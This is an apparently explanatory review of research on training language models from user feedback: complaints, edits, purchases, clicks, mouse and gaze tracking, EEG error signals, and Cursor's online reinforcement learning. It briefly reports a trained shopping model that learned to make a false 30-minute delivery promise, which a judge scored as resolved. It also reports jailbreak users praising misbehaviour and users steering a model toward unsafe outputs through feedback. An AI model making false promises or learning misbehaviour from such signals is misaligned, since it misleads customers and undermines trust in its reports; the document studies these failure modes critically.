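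The model's ability to interpret a reply also comes from earlier training, which often includes ratings and comparisons. These aren't strictly necessary, since Olmo3 improved a little even before its preference training. But if the model misinterprets a reply, self-distillation will reinforce the mistake, and it has no separate check to catch it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a sincere correction from a user's attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. RLHI's filter could reject some of those attempts, but it would also reject some reasonable requests.

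## Whether users' replies improve a model

A user's reply to an answer usually shows whether the user was pleased, and often includes details such as what was wrong. Most methods for learning from replies assume that these details are useful. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested this assumption on real chat logs in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) and got mixed results. In September 2026, another team responded that users' feedback does help, and that the usual way of scoring such experiments hides the improvement.

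### When and why users give feedback

Liu and colleagues used conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people are mostly trying out models to evaluate them, and WildChat, where they use ChatGPT for everyday tasks. The researchers marked every user message after the first in about 109 conversations, using the five categories from the 2024 count. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. The feedback rate is probably too high for LMSYS, because the researchers reused conversations already known to contain feedback. Only 34 of the conversations came from WildChat.

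They then checked samples of 1,000 for causes of complaints other than bad answers. Refusals weren't the cause, since models refused less than 3% of requests and did so about equally often whether or not a complaint followed. Poor requests were part of the cause in LMSYS. Requests that led to complaints averaged 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines seven qualities, such as how specific a request is, while random requests averaged 0.31. There was no such gap in WildChat.

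Praise can be a misleading training signal. The LMSYS requests that led to praise had the lowest quality of all, at 0.18, and many were jailbreaks in which the user encouraged the model to keep misbehaving. A developer who rewards whatever users praise would also reward some of this misbehaviour.

### Training on the content of complaints

For the training experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests from the logs, either *from scratch*, given only the user's request, or *with feedback*, also given the original answer and the user's complaint. Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new answers, with only the requests as input. They also tested training on whether users' replies were positive or negative, ignoring the replies' content. For this they used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which made answers that users had praised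 more likely and answers they had complained about less likely.

GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MTBench has 80 two-part questions averaging about 90 tokens. WildBench has real users' requests averaging about 500 tokens, of which the researchers used 500. These are the results of training on WildChat:

| Training | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
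|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| From scratch, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| With feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The important comparison is between the last two rows, because they use the same kind of request. Using the complaint raised MTBench scores by about half a point but lowered WildBench scores by 4.6 points for Vicuna and 19.9 for Mistral. With LMSYS data, the MTBench gain shrank to 0.15 for Vicuna and disappeared for Mistral, while WildBench scores fell by 4.2 and 7.5. Training on polarity did worse than the rewriting methods except with Vicuna on WildBench, where it scored slightly above training with feedback. This comparison is unfair to polarity training, because the rewriting methods also passed on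 the skill of a stronger model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ in how fully their prompts state what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for a status email, then complains that the draft is too casual. Training pairs the original request with a formal email, so the model learns to be formal without being asked. This might help with a short question, but WildBench requests tend to be explicit, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the stated ones less closely. The researchers didn't test this explanation. They also mention that WildBench may be too hard for targeted corrections to help.

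The set-up may have hurt the feedback condition in two other ways. First, GPT-4o-mini had to find the complaints itself, and in the fully marked conversations only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any feedback. Second, it was given the old, weaker answer only when it was also given the complaint, so it may have repeated some of that answer's faults. RLHI's comparison with rewrites from scratch had the same imbalance, but Jin and colleagues still found a benefit, using a judge that had information about each user's tastes.

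Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the new answers directly. The table shows how often the answer written with feedback beat the one written from scratch.

| Conversations | Reward model saw the complaint | Reward model did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 48% | 19% |
| WildChat | 44% | 9% |

The answers are the same in both columns. The feedback answers scored 29 and 35 percentage points lower when the judge couldn't see the complaint, so much of their apparent weakness came from the scoring. But even when the judge could see it, they came only close to even.

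### Repairing damaged answers

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, set out to show that the feedback works and the judge misses it. To be sure that each answer had a real fault, they created the faults themselves. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert one error of each of four kinds. In a status email, the errors might look like this:

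| Type of damage | Original | Damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| Swap cause and effect | "Testing is late because the transfer overran" | "The transfer overran because testing is late" |
| Omit something crucial | "Testing is a week late, but we still launch on 14 May" | "We still launch on 14 May" |
| Swap a name or number | "14 May" | "14 June" |
| Reverse the logic | "We launch only if the tests pass" | "We launch only if the tests fail" |

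Annotators checked 64 of the damaged answers and confirmed that 92% were wrong. They confirmed only 59% in a separate set of creative writing, so the main results exclude that set.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short user complaint for each error, such as "it's May, not June". Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each damaged answer with and without the complaint. Both revisions started from the same answer, which avoids the imbalance in the earlier experiment. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint. The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 real user complaints from public chat logs.

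| Answers | Model revising them | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Damaged | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

(For Qwen3-8B on damaged answers, the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8% instead, a gain of 32 points rather than 35.) Vaguer complaints helped less. A reply that pointed to the problem without giving the solution produced half to two-thirds of the gain, and one that said only "wrong" produced about a third.

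The results for damaged answers show convincingly that models fix more errors when someone tells them what the error is, as one would expect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they trained no models. Training is harder because the model has to learn from a complaint about one email to write a better email next time, when there is no complaint to read. Liu and colleagues' WildBench scores are a reason to doubt that the findings will carry over.

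### Judges that overlook the repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of the two revisions, this time without seeing the complaint. The last column covers just the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem.

| Answers | Model revising them | Preferred with feedback / without / tie | Chose the only revision that fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
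| Damaged | Gemini 3 Flash | 27% / 38% / 35% | 55% of 205 |
| Damaged | Qwen3-8B | 51% / 34% / 15% | 81% of 574 |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 33% / 55% / 12% | 34% of 215 |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 35% / 52% / 13% | 54% of 274 |

The overall preferences aren't necessarily mistakes, because if both revisions fixed the error, the one made without feedback may have improved something else as well. That explanation doesn't apply to the last column, at least for the damaged answers, and there the judge still missed the repair in nearly half of Gemini 3 Flash's cases.

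Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that models struggle to judge corrections to errors they can't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with the user's complaint. The judge also seems to prefer polished answers. Revisions made with feedback changed the substance more often and the style less often than unaided revisions did. When Gemini 3 Flash revised its unaided answers a second time, the judge preferred another unaided revision to one that used the complaint, by 57% to 29%.

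The paper's title goes too far, though. When the judge compared each damaged answer with the original, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of damage. It could detect these errors when the two answers were otherwise nearly identical, but missed them when the answers also differed in wording and structure. This resembles the earlier finding that a more assertive style makes LLM judges more likely to miss broken formatting rules. The problem also varies with the model that revises the answers. In a smaller trial with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, the judge picked the repaired answer in 95.2% of the cases with exactly one repaired answer.

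Giving the judge more information may be part of the remedy. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied the information shown to three LLM judges on seven benchmarks. They found that this mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. When a system rewrote its answers using advice from a judge that couldn't see the constraints, it ended up following instructions less well than at the start. The judge in the revision experiment similarly had to guess what the user had objected to.

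However, biased judging can't easily explain the WildBench results. The benchmark's questions come with no complaints that could be hidden, and the same GPT-4 judge gave higher scores on MTBench to models trained on feedback. Judges might miss more repairs on long, difficult questions, which would fit the evidence about errors that models can't fix, but nobody has shown that this happened.

### Following feedback and improving the answer

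The figures for real users depend on the measure of whether a revision resolved the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared this measure with human annotators' verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 on the 94 usable cases with damaged answers, but only 0.24 on the 63 with real ones. If the measure and the annotators each called 70% of revisions successful, for example, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, 68% with a kappa of 0.24 and 92% with a kappa of 0.81.

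Mistakes in the measure are also concentrated in the cases that matter most. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash really fixed the problem both with and without feedback in 700 of the 1,000 real cases, and the measure wrongly fails one in ten successful revisions, independently. It would then pass the revision with feedback and fail the one without in 63 cases, almost a third of the 215 in which the judge supposedly had only one correct choice. The judge's 34% accuracy in those 215 cases is therefore much weaker evidence than its 55% accuracy for damaged answers.

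A more basic problem is that the measure checks whether the revision did what the user wanted, which gives an advantage to a model that has read the complaint. With damaged answers, following the complaint also improves the answer, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the complaint about a known error. But real users can be mistaken. If a user gave the launch date as 14 May and later "corrects" the email to 15 May by accident, the measure would credit a revision that changes the date. A judge that sees only the original request would correctly prefer a revision that keeps 14 May.

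The measure's instructions include checking whether a revision introduced new errors, but the annotators said they couldn't rule these out themselves. Some complaints, such as "that's wrong", contain too little information to check a correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore call the measure an approximation for real data.

Correct feedback matters even more in training, because the model will repeat what it learns. In Kongsilp's simulated shopping tasks, the model tended to perform worse at the end when a larger share of the attempts it learned from had failed (rank correlation −0.81 across 97 two-week runs).

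### Feedback for everyone and feedback for one user

Even correct feedback may be useful to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Before their experiment, they used Gemini 3 Flash to discard complaints that wouldn't improve the answer for other people asking the same question. It kept 47.9% of the complaints. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these decisions.

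Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) made a finer division in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They used Qwen3-8B to split users' messages from WildChat into separate points, then judge whether an answer could fully satisfy the original request without each point.

| What the point is | Share | Reply to a status email |
|---|---|---|
| Something every satisfactory answer needs | 19.4% | "You left out the delay" |
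| An optional refinement | 42.9% | "Leave out the budget" |
| No reliable guide to a better answer | 37.7% | "Now write me a poem" |

A second model, with 14 billion parameters, produced almost the same shares. The 19.4% isn't directly comparable with the 47.9%, because the 47.9% is based on whole complaints and a looser standard. By either figure, though, most of what users say in reply shouldn't change how a model answers everybody.

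This may explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained general-purpose models on every complaint they found, including those that suited only one user, and tested the models on other people's requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed about half of the complaints, and tested each revision against the complaint that prompted it. Feedback could easily do harm in the first experiment and help in the second. Li and colleagues got better results by training on necessary corrections and optional refinements separately, a form of selective updating.

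Simulated feedback makes learning from users look easier than it is. Li and colleagues used another model to check whether feedback was relevant, specific and usable, and whether it identified what was wrong. Feedback from simulated users met all four criteria in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. The gap was almost as large when the researchers matched the types of task. The complaints about damaged answers were also simulated, so the gains from them are probably close to the most that feedback could achieve.

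A user's satisfaction with an answer helps predict which answers other people will consider better. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that learned from users' reactions in real chats, without preference pairs from annotators. On standard tests, they matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters. These results support learning from whether a reaction is positive or negative, but they don't show whether the words of a complaint add anything.

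### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would have to train models, as Liu and colleagues did, on revisions that differ only in the feedback, as in the later study. It might work as follows:

1. Collect complaints about a model's own answers, and separate those that apply to anyone from those that apply to one user.
2. Have the model revise each answer with the complaint, without it, and with a complaint taken from an unrelated conversation.
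3. Train a separate copy of the model on each set of revisions, giving it only the original request.
4. Test all the copies on new requests, both short and long.

The unrelated complaints would show whether a complaint's content matters or whether any prompt to change something has the same effect. The same control would help interpret the gains of about one point that Kleine Buening and colleagues got from randomly chosen conversations.

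The final test shouldn't depend on an uninformed LLM judge. For general feedback, programs or experts could check whether the new answers are correct. For personal feedback, the users who complained could compare the models' answers to their later requests without knowing which model wrote which answer. If those users were unavailable, a judge could use a checklist of each user's wishes, as Shi and colleagues did.

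If judges have been missing the benefits, the copy trained on relevant complaints should do best on the checked answers, even where an LLM judge rates another copy higher. If Liu and colleagues are right about unspoken wishes, that copy should do worse on long, detailed requests, even when experts do the checking. On present evidence, the most likely result is that general corrections help all users and personal ones help only the people who made them.

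## Learning from edits, clicks, gaze and brain signals

People who never comment on an answer may still rewrite the draft email, buy the recommended product or stop reading halfway. Developers want to learn from these actions partly because so few people use feedback buttons. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1% to 3% of users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, citing *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on learning from users' dissatisfaction.

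Actions differ in how directly they show what someone wanted. An edited email contains the text the person wanted, while a purchase shows only which product they chose. Reading time and brain activity are even harder to interpret.

### Edits

Suppose a draft email contains the sentence "Testing is a week late and the budget is nearly spent", and the user deletes the last six words before sending it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to train on this edit. Developers can train the model to imitate the user's version. They can apply DPO to the two versions as a preference pair, with the user's version preferred. Or they can calculate the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one version into the other, and use it as a penalty in reinforcement learning.

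Imitation works well if the user's edited version is what they wanted. But a user in a hurry may fix only the worst sentence, and the model then learns to write half-corrected emails. A preference pair assumes only that the edited version is better than the original.

To justify using edits as preference pairs, Misra and colleagues make an assumption about how people edit:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

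Here q(y′|x,y) is the probability that a user who receives draft y turns it into y′, and π⋆ is the best possible policy. If that policy is nine times as likely to write the email without the budget as the one with it, users must be nine times as likely to delete the budget as to add it. It follows that edits obey the Bradley–Terry formula, with

$$P(y'\text{ preferred})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

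where c is the amount of editing a draft can be expected to need and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. (The paper leaves β out of this line, but its own definitions imply it.)

Misra and colleagues also work out how much a model can improve by imitating users' edits. If a user has at least a 0.3 probability of turning any draft into the ideal email, editing removes at least 30% of the gap between the model's emails and the ideal ones. A model that imitated the edits perfectly could still be left with the other 70%.

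They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B as the writer and another language model as the user, whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. A thorough editor corrected everything it disliked, while a partial editor corrected a random selection. The thorough editor then revised the trained models' answers to 200 new requests. The table shows the edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

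| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As expected from the theory, imitation barely improved summaries when the editing had been partial. DPO was the best method for emails, but after thorough editing it made summaries worse than they were without training. This may be because the DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, although the researchers trimmed the repeated text. The last row describes a program that tries all three trained models and increasingly uses whichever needs the least editing. It was never the best option, but it always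 came within 0.09 of the best. The researchers did not test the penalty method because it was too hard to implement.

Another approach is to describe the user's preference in words. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, developed a method called CIPHER that does this without changing the model's weights:

1. After an edit, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain it, such as "no budget details in reports to the manager".
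2. The system stores the description with a numerical representation of the request.
3. For a new request, it finds the descriptions attached to the most similar earlier requests (one or five in the experiments), merges them and adds the result to the prompt.

If the user changes almost nothing, the system keeps the description it just used. This avoids training a separate model for each user, and users can read and correct the descriptions.

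GPT-4 simulated the user in the main test, again with preferences that varied by type of document. For instance, reports to superiors had to be structured and respectful, with a professional greeting and closing. Across 200 documents, the best version of CIPHER reduced total editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. When the prompt contained the true preferences, the reductions were 86% and 94%. Methods that learned one preference for all documents increased the editing of summaries by 20% to 35%, probably because they applied a style suited to one kind of document to all the others.

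Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit a mix of 20 summaries. The editors left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. But the researchers had told the editors which preference to apply, so even this test did not involve their own tastes.

Real edits have causes that these simulations leave out. The launch date may change after the assistant writes the draft, or a colleague may ask for another paragraph. To deal with this, the system for drafting outreach emails in *DoubleAgents* (2025) is instructed to learn only from edits to format and style and to ignore changes to content, such as dates. That rule would also discard the deletion of the budget, the edit most worth learning from in this example. An unedited draft is ambiguous too, since the user may have been satisfied or too busy to change it. Code that users keep,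 which the coding tool Cursor uses as a signal, is ambiguous for the same reason.

### Purchases and complaints in a shopping chat

A purchase shows which of the available products someone chose. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rank products, using logs from Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. The reward depends on where the model ranks the product the customer bought. If that product is in position k, the reward is 1/log₂(k+1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. The reward is 0 below tenth place and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

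This reward doesn't include the customer's reasons, so a second stage uses what customers said during the chat. A language model sorted their replies into types and discarded those in which the customer changed the subject or gave up, leaving 8,249 examples. In 66% of them, the customer added a requirement that the assistant could have inferred. Only 8% were explicit criticisms of the assistant for ignoring a stated requirement.

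This stage uses self-distillation much as Kleine Buening and colleagues did, but the teacher gets the type of feedback and a written explanation of it in addition to the customer's reply.

| Training | Bought product ranked first | Bought product in top ten | Problem resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Replies only | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
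| Purchases, then replies | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

The last column shows how often the new answer, written without access to the customer's reply, avoided the problem raised in that reply. Purchases mainly improved the rankings and replies mainly improved the answers, so the two kinds of feedback complement each other. But the gain from replies is modest, and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, identified the feedback and judged the answers.

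One of the paper's examples shows how this judge can go wrong. A customer asked for outfits that could arrive the same day, and the original assistant offered sets that would arrive the next day. The trained model recommended outfits from two of the same brands and claimed they qualified for 30-minute delivery. The judge counted the problem as resolved, but if these were the same products the original assistant had offered, the model had learned to make a false promise.

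Zhang and colleagues tested the model on old logs, so the results don't show whether customers would buy more or be happier with their purchases. A purchase may also result from a discount or a decision made before the chat, and a missing purchase is even less informative. In the delivery example, the researchers labelled the exchange a complete rejection because the customer neither replied nor bought anything, but the customer might just as well have left to ask someone's shirt size.

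### Clicks and likes in search results

Baidu's search engine can place an AI-written answer above its ordinary results. In *The Real, the Better*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 records of how users responded to such answers. Each record contained a query, the answer, and the numbers of page views, clicks, likes and dislikes. Many queries never recur, so the logs rarely contain two answers to the same query that could form a preference pair.

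The researchers first tried a classifier that predicts the four kinds of behaviour from a query and an answer. It then serves as the reward model, with the predictions combined as

$$r=\frac{\text{likes}-\text{dislikes}}{\text{page views}+\text{clicks}}$$

They first compress the scale of each count so that very popular queries don't dominate. The paper describes clicks as a positive sign, but in this formula more clicks lower the reward whenever likes exceed dislikes.

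Their main method, reinforcement learning with human behaviour (RLHB), uses two models trained against each other:

1. The *generator* gets a query and a description of how users should behave, such as "many likes, no dislikes", and writes an answer to match.
2. The *discriminator* gets a query, an answer and a description of behaviour, and estimates the probability that all three came from the real logs.
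3. The discriminator learns to tell real records from generated ones. The generator uses the discriminator's estimate as its reward and learns to write answers that pass as real.

After training, the generator always gets the description of the most favourable behaviour. The method can also learn from unpopular answers, because during training they are examples of what to write when the description mentions dislikes.

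Human raters judged RLHB about as good as ordinary RLHF, which trains on annotators' comparisons. Adding RLHB after RLHF produced a better answer than RLHF alone in 19% of comparisons and a worse one in 6%. The classifier method was less reliable and lowered the raters' satisfaction scores. GPT-4's ratings, however, showed no significant difference between models before and after training on users' behaviour. The evaluation did not include the most direct test, whether users clicked on or liked the new answers more often.

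These signals depend heavily on things other than the answer. Page views measure how many people searched for something, and the top of the page attracts attention whatever is there. A user may click because the answer was interesting, or because it was incomplete and they needed more.

Clicks are also rarer in chatbots because people seldom follow the links in an answer. Chang and colleagues mention a 2026 method that learns from copying as well as clicks. A user who copies text probably has some use for it, but may be copying it to ask a colleague whether it is true.

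### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues recorded how people read answers from four language models. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and kept data from 59 of them. Each worker picked an unfamiliar topic, asked at least three questions about it and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. Workers saw either one answer at a time or two side by side, and marked which they preferred. About ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the mouse pointer and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

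The dataset contains 1,336 of these multi-turn tasks, including 695 side-by-side comparisons. For the comparisons, the researchers trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to predict the preferred answer from features such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point the worker reached. Workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked and read more of each one.

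The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a version of DPO that allows for errors in the labels. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers these models gave before and after training on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Preferences predicted from | Accuracy | Gain in score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and answer length | 61% | 0.11 |
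| Mouse and answer length | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse, gaze and answer length | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own stated preferences | (not predicted) | 0.11 |

The paper's two main results, an accuracy of 64% and a gain of 0.35, therefore come from different predictors. The most accurate predictor produced a smaller gain than the one that used only the mouse, and the workers' stated preferences produced one of the smallest gains. Chang and colleagues think the stated preferences did badly because they carry no measure of confidence, whereas their DPO method gives more weight to confident predictions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the predictions based on text and those based on gaze went through the same method and also produced little gain.

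The gain of 0.35 is also small on a ten-point scale, and the scores all came from one language model. In a check with 30 questions and one of the eight models, human raters also gave the model higher scores after it was trained on mouse and gaze data. They did not rate the mouse-only version.

### Does the 64% hold up?

The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high because of how the researchers chose the features. They measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, which trains a predictor on four-fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been used for testing. But they had already trained a random forest on all the data and kept only the 50 features it relied on most, so they had used the test answers to choose the features. A feature that matched workers' preferences by chance could be selected for that reason and then appear to predict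 them in the test.

Accuracy with all the features kept, which doesn't have this problem, was 61%. Behaviour therefore seems to add about 5 percentage points to the text-only result. Some of the other 3 or so points from removing features may be real, since dropping useless features can help a predictor. Repeating the selection within each training set would test this. With only 695 comparisons, chance could also move any of these accuracies by about 2 points.

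The gain after DPO is less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers measured it on different questions. But the predicted preferences used for training may still have been more accurate than those a real system could obtain.

The predictor also learned to interpret mouse movements from preferences that workers had stated in a fixed form. Without those labels, a long pause over an answer could have meant either interest or confusion. A company might collect labels from a small group and apply the predictor to everyone else, but it would need to check that other people read the same way.

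Unlike an ordinary reward model, the predictor needs a record of somebody reading the answer, so people would have to read new answers in every round of training.

### Why the mouse matters more for long answers

Long answers did not fit in their boxes on the study's website, so workers had to move the mouse into the box and scroll to read the rest. The mouse position therefore followed their reading. With short answers, workers could leave the mouse anywhere, and gaze was more useful than mouse position. The correlation between mouse and gaze was weak for short answers and strong for medium and long ones. The gain from mouse-based training also grew with length, from 0.22 for short answers to 0.43 for long ones.

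Part of the mouse signal therefore comes from the page layout. A website that showed the full answer, or a phone with no pointer, would produce different data. Position on the screen also matters, since workers read the left answer faster than the right one and looked at different parts of each.

Reading time depends on more than interest. The researchers tried to exclude the time workers spent typing or marking their preferences, but a confusing paragraph still takes longer to read than a clear one, and a tired worker may skim two good answers. People may also be interested in an answer that is bad for them, such as one that is alarming but false.

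### Brain signals as a reward for robots

When people see a robot make a mistake, their brain activity often changes in a characteristic way, known as an error-related potential. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect this change through electrodes on the scalp. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes a system that turns this response into a reward. A decoder estimates the probability p that a two-second stretch of EEG contains an error response, and the robot receives a reward of 1 − p, plus rewards for finishing the task and penalties for hitting things.

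The robot was a simulated arm that had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without touching four obstacles. The EEG came from 12 people. The decoder was usually right 70% to 90% of the time, even though the researchers tested it on each person after training it on the others. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in the last third of training.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Finishing the task and avoiding collisions | 0% |
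| The same, plus decoded brain signals | 39% |
| The same, plus a hand-written reward for following a good path | 54% |

The brain signals clearly helped, although success varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. But the 12 people never saw the simulated arm. They had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, and the researchers replayed their recorded EEG during the simulation. Software presumably had to match the recordings to the arm's mistakes. If so, the experiment shows that a robot can learn from a noisy error detector, but not that people's brains respond usefully to the details of an arm's path.

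The noise matters more when mistakes are rare. Suppose the robot makes a mistake in 10% of its movements, and the decoder is right 80% of the time for both mistakes and correct movements. Out of 100 movements, the decoder will flag 8 of the 10 mistakes and 18 of the 90 correct movements, so about 70% of the movements it flags will be correct. The robot can still learn, because mistakes get a lower reward on average, but it needs many examples.

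A later study, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), reports that error signals decoded from brain activity helped a seven-joint robot arm learn faster to reach past obstacles. The benefit depended on how much weight the reward gave these signals. With the best weight, the arm learned faster with every participant's signals than with a reward for success alone.

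An error response is much like an involuntary thumbs-down. It shows that something looked wrong to the person, but not what the robot should have done. Surprise at a safe but unusual movement might trigger it, and fatigue, wandering attention or a loose electrode could hide or distort it.

### Consent

Using each of these signals requires a different kind of permission. Edits contain the user's own writing, often with confidential details about other people. The user can agree to training on their emails, but the manager and clients named in them haven't been asked. CIPHER reduces this problem somewhat by storing descriptions of preferences instead of the documents, though a description can also reveal private information.

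Jiang and colleagues write that Baidu collected its data anonymously, and Zhang and colleagues write that they anonymised theirs. Neither paper describes asking users whether a company could train on their behaviour. Anonymity makes it harder to trace a record to a person, but it doesn't show that the person agreed to that use. A conversation about a gift or a medical purchase can also identify someone without naming them.

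In the mouse-and-gaze study, the researchers asked workers for consent, had approval from an ethics board, stored no video, and removed workers' identities before releasing the data. They warn that their results may encourage companies to track people without permission, which is easier with the mouse than with gaze. Browsers ask users before a website can use the webcam, but a site can record pointer movements without asking. People who know that a site records their pointer may still not expect it to infer which answers they like.

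People notice when EEG is recorded from their scalp, so secret collection is less of a worry, but reuse is a harder problem. The 12 people in the robot experiment took part in one study, and other researchers later used the public recordings to train a different robot. Consent to record brain signals therefore needs to cover later uses, especially since people can't choose which error responses they produce.

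## Updating a deployed model from its own use

Most of the experiments so far trained a model once, on a log of past exchanges that often contained another model's answers. In continuous learning, the model that wrote the draft email also learns from the user's reaction, and the updated version serves the next user. This removes the mismatch in the WildChat experiments, where users' complaints referred to ChatGPT's answers. It also creates a loop, because if the system misreads one day's reactions, the model writes differently the next day, which changes the reactions it later learns from.

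### Learning when not to make a suggestion

Cursor, the coding tool mentioned earlier, runs loops like this on its users' work. One of them trains Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

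$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model jumps to other places in the code.

This feedback is natural because nobody asks the programmer for a judgement, but it reaches the model as one of two values, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

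The updates rely on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)\big]$$

Training adjusts the model's weights θ to increase the average reward J. It raises or lowers the log-probability of each action a, given the state s of the user's code, in proportion to the reward R that the action earned. The average has to run over actions that the current model takes, which is why on-policy data matters.

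Suppose users accept only 10% of suggestions in some situation, and training has reduced the model's rate of making suggestions there from 80% to 20%. Data from before the change contains four times as many rejections as the current model would cause. Reusing that data would discourage suggestions four times too strongly, and the model might stop making them in similar situations where users want them. In 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version of Tab and collect fresh data for the next training step.

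The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and mainly saw fewer that they didn't want.

Acceptance can also be a poor target. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A programmer will nearly always accept a closing bracket, for example. GitHub now also optimises for other measures, such as how many of the suggested characters users accept and keep.

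### A new coding model every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar loop for it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
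2. Other software turns billions of tokens of these exchanges into rewards.
3. Training uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything they cover.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

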